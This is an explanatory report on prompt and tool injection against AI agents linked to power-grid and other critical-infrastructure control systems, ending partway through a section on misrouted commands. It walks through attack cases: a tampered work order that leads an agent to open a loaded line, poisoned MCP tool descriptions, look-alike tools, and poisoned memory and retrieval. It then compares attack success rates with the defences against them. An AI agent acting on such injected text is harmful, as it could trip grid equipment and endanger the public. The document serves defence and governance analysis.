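# Tool injection and the governance of AI agents in power grids and other critical infrastructure

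## How AI agents connect to grid control systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls other software, reads the results and continues towards a goal. Research groups have connected such agents to the software that engineers use to study power grids, and by 2026 some utilities were using them for planning work. The programs an agent can call are its tools, and a tool may do anything from fetching yesterday's demand to, in principle, opening a switch. Tool injection is the use of planted text, misleading tool descriptions or falsified tool results to make an agent issue a call that its operator did not intend. Governance of these agents means the access limits, checks, records and rules that guard against such calls and ordinary errors. How much harm a bad call can do depends on the system it reaches.

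### How operators run a grid

Generators must produce as much power as customers consume at every moment, because wires store practically none. Within seconds, a mismatch makes the grid's frequency drift away from 50 or 60 hertz. High-voltage transmission lines carry power between regions, and lower-voltage distribution networks carry it to customers. Lines, generators and loads meet at junctions called buses, and circuit breakers connect or disconnect them. The US system has roughly 200 million access points, 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire, according to Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

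Control room operators see the state of the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system that collects measurements and breaker positions from substations every few seconds and sends commands back to them. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The energy management system, a suite of programs that runs on top of SCADA, turns raw readings into information operators can act on.

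Those readings are incomplete, and some are wrong. The energy management system therefore calculates a state estimate, the set of voltages and flows that best fits the measurements, given a model of how the lines connect. Because there are more measurements than the calculation needs, the software can often detect and discard a reading that is inconsistent with the rest. The state estimate can also feed a digital twin, a computer model of the grid that engineers use to calculate what an action would do before anyone takes it.

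Operators intervene mainly by dispatch and switching. Dispatch sets how much each generator produces, usually by solving an optimisation problem, called optimal power flow, for the cheapest schedule the network can carry. Switching opens and closes breakers, and the order matters because a grid can go outside its limits partway through a sequence even if it is within them at the end. The main limits are each line's rating, above which it overheats, and voltage, which typically has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its design value.

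The grid must meet its limits now and also survive the sudden loss of any one element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule. Software tests it by removing each element from the model in turn and recalculating the flows. A network with 1,000 elements needs 1,000 such calculations, and testing every pair of losses (N-2) would take 499,500.

### The agent loop and the tool call

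A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools. The program parses the model's output, runs the tool it names, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model to continue. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches its step limit.

The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives a worked example of an agent that repairs faults on a simulated network. In the first round, the agent disconnects a line, runs a power flow (the calculation of all voltages and flows) and checks for violations. Voltages at buses 5 and 7 are too high, so in the second round the agent lowers the generators' setpoints. The surrounding software validates that action, applies it to the network model and runs the power flow again to check whether it worked.

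Each of these actions is a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. An invented one might look like this:

```json
{"tool": "simulate_line_outage",
 "arguments": {"line": "L-214", "time": "2026-11-12T18:00"}}
```

A call to open a real breaker would have the same form as a call to run a calculation. The two would differ only in the tool's name and the program it runs.

Developers decide which tools an agent can request. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an agent built on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. The agent has nine tools: two for finding and fetching data, two for notifications, one for the layout of the network, two for simulations and two for starting forecasts. The model may output only a request for one of these tools or a final answer.

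Many newer systems offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools on a server. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE, the French transmission operator, used MCP to give agents access to its own simulator. The server offers 34 tools, 16 of which inspect, modify or manage the network model. Most MCP servers treat each call as independent, but a grid study involves loading a network, changing it and then analysing the changed version, so RTE's server keeps the network in memory throughout a session.

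Part of the appeal of MCP servers is that they can be shared. According to *Grid-Orch* (2026), the PowerAgent project has released an open-source collection of them for several power-system simulators. Installing a server also installs its tool descriptions, which the model reads when choosing a tool.

### From a sentence to a breaker

Suppose an operator types, "Line 214 is close to its limit. Find a way to relieve it and carry it out." In a fully connected system, the request would go through roughly the following steps, and outside material would enter at nearly every one.

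1. The operator's sentence enters the conversation, together with anything pasted alongside it, such as an email or a contractor's work order.
2. The surrounding program adds its standing instructions and the tool descriptions. The descriptions come from whoever wrote the tool server.
3. The agent gathers context: asset records, outage plans, weather, market information. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, a proposed framework for agents in energy systems, regard this self-directed gathering as the core of what an agent adds to existing automation. Much of the material is free text that other people wrote.
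4. The agent calls a study tool, which loads current conditions into the digital twin. Field measurements enter here, with whatever errors or falsifications they carry.
5. The tool returns numbers, and often labels and descriptions too. One of the attacks that Mylonas and colleagues tested hides an instruction in the descriptions of grid elements that the network-layout tool returns.
6. The agent may draw on its notes from earlier sessions, or pass part of the job to another agent and read the reply.
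7. The agent proposes a command. A gate, meaning a check outside the agent that releases or blocks each action, may stand at this point, and so may a human approver. Both may have to judge the proposal by data that came in earlier.
8. SCADA carries the released command to a device at the substation, which operates the breaker at the address given. Fresh measurements flow back and the loop starts again.

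Most of this material reaches the model as a single stream of text before the agent proposes anything. The model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text as an instruction although the text's author has no right to instruct it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary learned controller does not have this weakness. Developers fix its inputs in advance as a list of typed values, so a sentence in a maintenance log cannot become an input.

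The agent on this path belongs to the operator and works with the operator's permissions, even while someone else is misleading it. Attackers also use their own agents. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used them against government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, MeriTalk reported. An attacker's agent still has to break in, but firewalls and passwords do little against a manipulated agent because it is already inside.

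### Three degrees of connection

Published systems differ in how much control they give the agent. Some agents only answer questions from manuals, alarms or measurements, so the only direct harm they can do is to mislead the reader. Others test changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, and report what would happen. An agent that sends commands changes the grid itself, so it can do harm without misleading anyone.

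The table places the better-known systems on this scale. Its entries for the grid agents rely mostly on comparisons by Mylonas and colleagues and by Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, 2026). The building agent comes from *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026).

| System | Degree | What it does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT | Questions | Supports operators with answers that a digital twin helps to validate | A digital twin |
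| GridMind | Studies | Solves optimal power flow and looks for harmful N-1 outages | Test networks of 14 to 300 buses |
| X-GridAgent | Studies | Splits an analysis into steps and coordinates them | A synthetic model of the Texas grid |
| RTE's MCP server | Studies | Opens a full grid simulator to agents | Test networks and RTE's real-size grid models |
| Grid-Agent | Commands, simulated | Clears violations by switching, battery use and cutting load | Test networks of 14 to 69 buses |
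| OptAgent | Studies and control settings | Coordinates 11 specialist agents with 72 MCP tools for heating, cooling, batteries and solar | Simulated buildings |

Grid-Agent comes closest to the work of a control room, because its actions include switching and load shedding, which operators use in an emergency. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) notes in a short survey of the field that a second agent first tests these actions in a sandbox. But the network that then receives them is also simulated. A developer could in principle replace the simulator with a connector to SCADA, and the language model would still write calls of the same form. The degree of connection therefore depends on the installation, and a capable model may be installed at any of the three degrees.

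OptAgent shows why researchers stay with simulators. Jiang and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to let agents learn by trial and error on physical buildings because of safety, time and cost. These objections presumably apply more strongly to transmission lines than to heating systems.

### What runs on live equipment in late 2026

Zhang and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that agentic systems remain rare in energy and that the few existing prototypes act, observe the results and correct themselves entirely within a simulator. Their examples are GridMind, Grid-Agent and X-GridAgent. Announcements by utilities and grid operators largely support this claim, but they also describe agents in use in planning offices, which the claim omits.

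In the clearest case, Duke Energy's engineers use agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for parts of interconnection studies, which establish whether a new power plant or large customer can connect safely. AWS says the agents cut manual data preparation from about two weeks to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Conventional simulation software does the calculation and engineers make the final decisions. The agents therefore run studies on a real utility's grid models but don't control any grid equipment.

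Southern California Edison has worked with the company ThinkLabs on something similar. In *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Deploy Scalable Grid Solutions* (2026), an announcement carried by the Los Angeles Times, ThinkLabs described agents that report violations and recommend remedies such as batteries or a changed network layout. It advertised an engineering report in under 90 seconds, compared with the 30 to 35 days such requests now take. Most of that time is spent in a queue, so a fairer comparison is with the six hours an engineer spends on an average project. That comparison still relies on the vendor's own figures.

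*A-CPES* also argues that an agent is ineffective unless operators let it handle the whole process, from accepting a goal to executing the switching sequence, because an agent that only plans leaves the sequence and its safety to people. If AWS's figure is roughly right, this claim is too strong, since Duke's engineers are saving days of work with agents that execute nothing on the grid. This also matters for safety, because it means a utility can get some of the benefit of agents without connecting them to equipment.

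Work closer to the control room is still at the testing stage. Picault and Goubet ran first tests on full-size models of the French grid, and they list reliable long workflows, traceable results, access control and audit logs among the problems that remain before operational deployment. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with AWS to evaluate AI tools for grid operators, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tests take place in the laboratory's operations centre, which AZoM's *PNNL Launches AI Initiative to Strengthen National Power Grid Security* describes as a control-room simulator. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which presents an agent for connection studies and is unrelated to the similarly named GridMind, also leaves integration with energy management systems and SCADA to future work. Its agent chose the right tool in 84% of the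 tests in a 50-scenario benchmark, which is tolerable if an engineer reviews the study but poor for switching.

None of these organisations describes a language-model agent with authority to operate live grid equipment, but they are all American or French. The large Chinese grid companies may have deployed such agents without announcing it in English. Regulators also lack complete information about their own utilities' use of AI, judging by recent efforts to collect it in two states. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, starting within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and a ratepayer advocate asked for a review of whether AI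 helps to manage electric, gas and water systems there.

Statements from CISA and RAND are not evidence that AI agents control grid equipment, though they may seem to be. CISA (2026), announcing joint guidance with partner agencies in May, described agentic AI as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments. That may well be true of government and industry at large, but it does not show that agents operate breakers, since an agent that sorts maintenance tickets at a utility would arguably count. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, but it does not describe these systems as language-model agents. Tool injection does not apply to a program that classifies faults from sensor readings, because such a program does not take instructions from text.

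Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in October 2026 that they were developing industrial agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The companies say staff will keep control of critical decisions, so how much control staff keep will depend on which decisions the companies count as critical.

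### Performance as networks grow

Most published tests are too easy to show whether an agent could reliably do a control room's analysis if allowed to. Tsybina and colleagues, two of whom work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, observe that the largest networks in the literature have roughly 100 to 200 buses. They also object that the test networks in the GridMind study have effectively unlimited transmission capacity, which removes the hard part of the problem because no line can overload.

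Their own July 2026 study uses a generic agent built from design elements common to published systems. They cut a standard test network to 100 buses, added realistic constraints and tiled copies of it to reach 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 buses. The six prompts get harder as the agent has to chain together more operations. At Level 1, it must find every bus that can host a new 100-megawatt load. At Level 2, it must determine whether generators could supply enough reactive power, the component of power that supports voltage. Level 3 requires an N-1 test around a new load, and Level 6 requires an N-2 test with suggested remedies. Two models, one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, attempted each prompt ten times on each network.

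The results were identical at 100 and 1,000 buses. The OpenAI model solved Levels 1 and 2 in all ten attempts. The DeepSeek model solved Level 2 every time but Level 1 in only five attempts. In the other five, it left out the reactive part of the load, identified the omission and submitted a corrected request. Its tool software then returned the old, wrong result from its cache, because the cache did not distinguish requests by reactive load.

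No run at 10,000 or 100,000 buses returned anything. Tsybina and colleagues attribute this to the code behind the agent, not the language model. The program copied the entire network for each candidate location, so the computation grew with roughly the square of the network's size. It also sent the model a list of every element, which was more text than the model could take in. A newer version responds to the two easier prompts at 10,000 buses, but the team has not yet published those results. Memory remains an obstacle at 100,000 buses.

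Task difficulty was a bigger obstacle than network size. Levels 3 to 6 produced no results on any network. The OpenAI model used between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) trying to work out what counts as a contingency, or possible outage, and never sent one to the solver. The failure is concerning because Level 3 is a small version of the N-1 test that every control room depends on.

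This result contrasts with RTE's experience, where Picault and Goubet report that an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis, including on real-size grids. The tools probably explain the difference. RTE's server offers N-1 analysis as a ready-made function, while the generic agent had to work out the procedure from simpler parts. If that is right, an agent's competence in this field depends at least as much on what engineers build into the tools as on the model, and a stronger model would not necessarily close the gap. Both results should be treated with caution, since RTE has published no success rates and the Oak Ridge team tested only one agent.

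The study also found that even when the solver had run correctly, the models' additional advice, such as which option was cheapest, did not consistently match the solver's numbers. This deserves more attention than the study gives it, because an operator who reads only the summary would see no sign of the mismatch.

### Telecommunications and water

Telecommunications operators have gone further with agents, but the pattern is the same. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed 185 records on agents in network and IT operations and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much thinner evidence for agents that change configurations. Telecommunications operators can apply a change to a small part of the network first, watch it, and roll it back automatically if performance drops. Grid operators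 mostly lack this safeguard, because when a transmission line opens, its flow shifts to other lines at once, and closing it again may come too late if one of those has overloaded and tripped in the meantime.

Water moves slowly, and tanks often give operators hours to notice a mistake, but a wrong chemical dose can reach customers without any visible sign. The sector's particular difficulty is its many small utilities. In July 2026 an attack struck the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone, TechRadar reported. US agencies had warned months earlier that hacktivists were getting into control devices in water and other sectors through poorly secured remote-desktop connections on the open internet, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025). These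 intrusions did not need a utility's own AI agent, but they suggest that an agent installed for office tasks at a small waterworks might be able to reach a pump that nobody meant it to access.

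## Injected text that becomes a command

An outsider may be able to misuse an operator's agent without breaking into it, just by writing something that the agent will later read. Security researchers have studied this weakness, called prompt injection, since 2022. Developers have made the attack much harder, but the best models still sometimes fail, and the models that a utility could run on its own computers fail far more often.

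### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters text into the agent's input, where an authorised user would normally type. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in a document, message, web page or tool result, and the agent reads it while working for someone else. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, makes the same distinction. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, points out that the indirect attacker need not be a user of the system. Someone with no login at a utility could therefore attempt an attack if the utility's agent reads documents that this person can alter.

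A jailbreak is a different attack from prompt injection, although some of the techniques overlap. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its developer's safety limits, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate problems for this reason. Opening a transmission line is routine work that breaks no developer's safety limit, so the only thing wrong with an injected request to open one may be who made it.

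In false data injection, the attacker falsifies measurements to shift the operator's state estimate. The attack contains no instructions and works just as well on a grid without AI. An agent that reads the false measurements still pursues the operator's goal, but with wrong facts, whereas prompt injection can change the goal itself.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the operator's request and the work order that a tool has just returned as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority. But this priority is a learned tendency that the right text can overcome. The model computes each new token from the whole sequence, so a sentence in the work order can influence which tool the model chooses.

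The problem resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website pastes a visitor's entry straight into a query, the visitor can enter SQL and the database will run it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's entry separate so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for instructions.

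Maintenance work adds another difficulty, because a genuine work order should influence what the agent does. Work orders are full of instructions to isolate equipment and reset devices, and a model that ignored them all would be of little use. The model would have to judge whether the author of each sentence had the authority to request that action, but the sentence itself rarely contains reliable evidence of this.

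### A tampered work order

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order that leads an agent to open a heavily loaded line in order to clear a diagnostic code. With some invented details, the attack could go as follows.

A relay, the device that trips a breaker when it detects a fault, reports a diagnostic code after a harmless communications failure. A technician files a work order to reset it. An attacker who has gained access to a contractor's ticketing account edits the order to say that line L-214 must be opened before the reset. The operator, unaware of the edit, asks the agent to clear the code.

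The agent first calls the ticketing tool, which returns the relay's number, the code and a free-text procedure. The false step appears in the same field as the genuine steps and is written in the same style.

The agent then plans how to clear the code, which the procedure appears to explain. Opening the line therefore looks like part of the operator's task, which makes the attack hard to resist. Disguising a malicious action as a prerequisite of the user's task is a common technique, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The strongest attacking model that Kurakin and colleagues tested was also better than weaker ones at making the injected call look necessary for the task.

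Finally, the agent issues the tool call:

```json
{"tool": "open_line",
 "arguments": {"line": "L-214", "reason": "Required before relay reset"}}
```

The receiving software checks the call against the tool's schema, which defines the fields and their allowed values. The tool exists, L-214 is a real line and the agent has permission to switch it. The call passes every check because the checks cover only the form of the command and the sender's rights.

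The harm depends on the state of the grid. Under the N-1 rule, a grid should survive the loss of any one line, so on a normal day the false opening would use up the safety margin without overloading anything. Suppose a storm has just taken out one of three parallel lines and the operators have not yet rearranged the flows. L-214 carries 420 megawatts and the other surviving line carries 300, and each is rated for 500. When L-214 opens, its flow shifts to the other line, which could then carry as much as 720 megawatts, 44% above its rating. The schema does not include flows, so the command would pass the schema check in either case.

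### Channels in a control room

Rafy names several places where untrusted text could reach a control-room agent, including tickets, vendor documents, alarm annotations and equipment descriptions. Who can write to each of them varies between utilities, but the usual picture is roughly this:

| Channel | Who can write to it | Why an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets and work orders | Field crews, contractors, other departments | To learn what work is due |
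| Vendor documents | The manufacturer, or anyone who can replace the file | To find settings and reset steps |
| Alarm annotations | Operators and engineers | To interpret an alarm |
| Equipment descriptions | Whoever maintains the asset records or network model | To match names to lines and breakers |
| Retrieved procedures | Authors of any document in the searchable library | To follow the utility's own rules |
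| Stored memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | To continue earlier work |

It is harder to hide an instruction in a bare measurement than in text, because a voltage field holds only a number. But tools often return labels with the numbers, and Mylonas and colleagues hid an instruction in the descriptions of grid elements in their attack. The descriptions of the tools themselves can also carry instructions.

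Retrieved procedures are a particular concern because staff tend to trust them. Many agents search a document library and add the best-matching passages to the prompt. Dehghantanha cites research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer a system's answers. An attacker has to plant such a document only once, and it can stay in the library until someone asks a matching question.

An attack can persist in an agent's stored memory after its source is gone. An agent that notes down the false step from the work order may apply it to another relay weeks later, when nobody is looking at the order any more. The note would remain even if someone deleted the order. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can carry a corrupted premise forward indefinitely in this way.

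### How often current models still fail

The early measurements are now mainly of historical interest. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection against real applications in 2023, and the benchmark AgentDojo followed in 2024 with a fixed set of attacks. By autumn 2025, fixed attacks mostly no longer worked on leading models, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Newer tests therefore let people or other models adapt the attack until it works.

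*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The security company Gray Swan, which ran the competition, now also compares newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

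Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a more general Gray Swan test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual 95% confidence bound. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, appears to have failed on 2.87% of indirect attacks, since *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives its resistance as 97.13%.

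The results for the newest models depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Swarm of attacking agents | 150 | 13% | Kurakin and colleagues |
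| Gemini 4 Argon | Swarm of attacking agents | 320 | 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Swarm of attacking agents | 320 | 90% | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Swarm of attacking agents | 320 | 99% each | Kurakin and colleagues |

Repeated attempts raise the success rate, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. A single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10, or 38%, and at least one of a hundred with probability 99%. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Vulnerability evidently varies widely between situations, so a utility cannot infer from the average how easily an attack would succeed in its own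 control room.

An agent's resistance to injection also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when it operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, and in 57.1% with added safeguards. None of these settings is a control room, so a good score is weak evidence that a grid agent would resist injection.

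The swarm test by Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind is probably the closest guide. In each of its 100 scenarios, the model had tools from two unrelated fields, and the user's task needed only one of them. The attackers could alter the last tool result, and they had to make the model call one specific tool from the other field with the right arguments. In one scenario, they had to get a model that was booking a tutoring session to add an entry to a health tracker. Sixteen agents worked on each attack, sharing notes and seeing how the model responded.

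The calls were not necessarily harmful, because the team wanted to test whether a model obeys only those with the authority to instruct it, separately from whether it recognises danger. A command to open a power line looks more like one of these innocuous calls than like an attempt to steal passwords, so a model's general knowledge of security is likely to give a grid agent little protection.

The test was harsher than real conditions in other ways. Google's defences outside the model were switched off, and an attacker who plants a work order seldom sees what the agent does with it. The attacker could still practise on the same model elsewhere. Practising on a different model is less reliable. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an openly available model, but on none of the closed models.

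Two of the swarm results should particularly worry utilities. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in more than 96% of scenarios against every weaker attacking model, but in only 87% when the attacker was Argon itself. Resistance measured at installation may therefore decline over a control system's years in service, as attackers get better models. The three open-weight models in the test, whose files anyone can download and run, resisted only 1% of attacks. A utility that wants to keep its agent off the internet would probably have to host a model of this kind.

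### Filters, markers and training

The simplest defence is a filter that looks for suspicious text before the model reads it. Rafy compared defences in a simulation on a 14-bus network. The simulation used a program instead of a language model to propose harmful commands at a set rate, and 421 of 500 trials under attack produced one. A filter for visible attack markers reduced the number executed to 210, though the size of that reduction depends on the mix of attacks Rafy chose. The filter caught blatant overrides and role-play but missed disguised instructions and poisoned procedures. The false step in the work order is the kind of attack it missed.

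Commercial filters use trained classifiers instead of lists of phrases, and they do better against known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested four of these filters in a study of 12 published defences. Their attacks adapted to each defence, using the filter's confidence score as feedback, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% against the fourth. Many successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a stricter filter would also have blocked more legitimate text. For a utility, that could mean delaying genuine work orders. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters can still stop crude attacks with little computation.

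Other defences try to make the boundary between trusted and untrusted text clearer to the model. Spotlighting marks it with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Repeating the operator's request would also not help much with the work order, because the false step is presented as serving that request.

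Training models to resist injection has a mixed record. Fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A more promising method is to train the model against an attacker that keeps improving, which is how OpenAI uses its attacking model GPT-Red, according to Kurakin and colleagues. GPT-Red also generated the direct attacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 test, so the 0.05% failure rate may be partly due to the model's familiarity with that attacker.

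Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and sometimes more information than a real attacker would have, so these defences would not necessarily fail 90% of the time in use. But their results do show that a near-zero attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence of security, and a utility should not accept one from a vendor as proof.

### Separating the plan from the data

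CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes a different approach. It does not try to recognise malicious text. It turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted language, and a separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. For the request to clear the relay's code, the program might be:

```python
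order = read_work_order("WO-5817")
relay = extract(order, "relay_id")
code  = extract(order, "diagnostic_code")
reset_code(relay, code)
```

The work order can supply values to this program but cannot add lines to it. The program contains no command to open L-214, so the attack fails however persuasive the text is. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes the protection as deterministic, whereas a detector only makes a successful attack less likely.

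With CaMeL, an attacker can still change the relay number in the work order, so that the right command reaches the wrong device, unless a rule in the interpreter catches it. The problem is harder when the operator asks the agent to carry out the work order. The steps then have to come from the untrusted text, and the system must either refuse or let that text shape the plan. CaMeL is therefore strongest on tasks whose steps the utility knows in advance. Those are also the tasks that ordinary automation handles best, so the utility may gain little from using an agent.

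### Whether anyone can fix it

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and detection, marking and training are all attempts to add one. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Developers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks they cannot fully fix a language model. He therefore advises them to assume that an attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow, and says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

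The argument is sound, but it establishes only that a model cannot be guaranteed to resist injected commands, not how low the failure rate can go. Control rooms already rely on people, and a convincing phone call can mislead them too. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. Defenders' strongest argument is for layering safeguards, because an attack would have to get past a trained model, then a classifier, then fixed limits on what the agent may do.

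Layers of defense help less when they share a weakness. If a model and a detector each missed 2% of attacks independently, only 0.04% would get past both. But Nasr and colleagues still got attacks past several detectors combined, because one text can be written to fool them all. Fixed limits outside the model do not have this weakness, and the two sides largely agree on the need for more than detection and training. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone, and Kurakin and colleagues advise against relying on model training alone. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

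The remaining dispute is over which tasks agents should be given despite the leftover risk. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC wrote with agencies from four other countries, recommends agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out switching. The comparison with human operators supports this caution, because a caller has to mislead operators one at a time, whereas a single altered vendor manual could reach the agents of every utility that loads it. Agents built on the same model would probably make the same mistake.

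## Commands sent to the wrong tool or the wrong equipment

A misrouted command is a well-formed command that reaches the wrong tool, server or piece of equipment. Text planted in a document can cause one, as the tampered work order did. An attacker can also supply a deceptive tool that leads the agent to choose wrongly. The agent can make a mistake with no attacker involved, or it can act on systems outside its assigned scope. The receiving software may get the same message in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a model that resisted every injected instruction could still enter the wrong line number by mistake.

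### How an agent finds its tools

MCP divides the work among a host, a client and servers. The host is the application the operator uses, and it passes text to and from the language model. The client is the part of the host that manages connections to the servers, which offer the tools. When the client requests a server's list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The host adds this list to the model's context. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the call to the server that offers it.

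*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, explains that a client can connect to several servers at once and merge their tools into a single list. A control-room agent's list might therefore include both `open_line` from the utility's switching server and `get_ice_forecast` from a weather company's server.

In conventional software, a developer decides in advance which function the program will call, and the function's description is only documentation. An MCP agent chooses its tools while it is running, based on descriptions written by each server's author. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text can steer the agent before any tool has run. The protocol does not verify that the server is the one its name suggests, that the descriptions match the code or that the server reports results truthfully.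 A utility can check some of this when it installs a server.

### Deceptive tools

Suppose a utility connects its agent to a weather company's server. An intruder in the weather company's systems adds an instruction to the forecast tool's description to open a power line before requesting its forecast, so that the line's ice sensor can recalibrate. The model reads this poisoned description as soon as the tool list loads, so the attack can succeed even if the agent never requests a forecast. Reviewing the description at installation may not help, because whoever controls the server can change it later. Gaire and colleagues list this trick, known as a rug pull, among the main threats to MCP users.

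An attacker can also offer a tool whose name resembles a genuine one. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) made such look-alikes by adding `_v1` to the names of real tools. An agent has little basis for choosing between `get_line_rating` and `get_line_rating_v1`. If the look-alike returns a rating of 700 megawatts for a line that can carry 500, an overload will appear safe. An attacker can also copy the genuine tool's description and add praise, such as "This is the best tool in the world."

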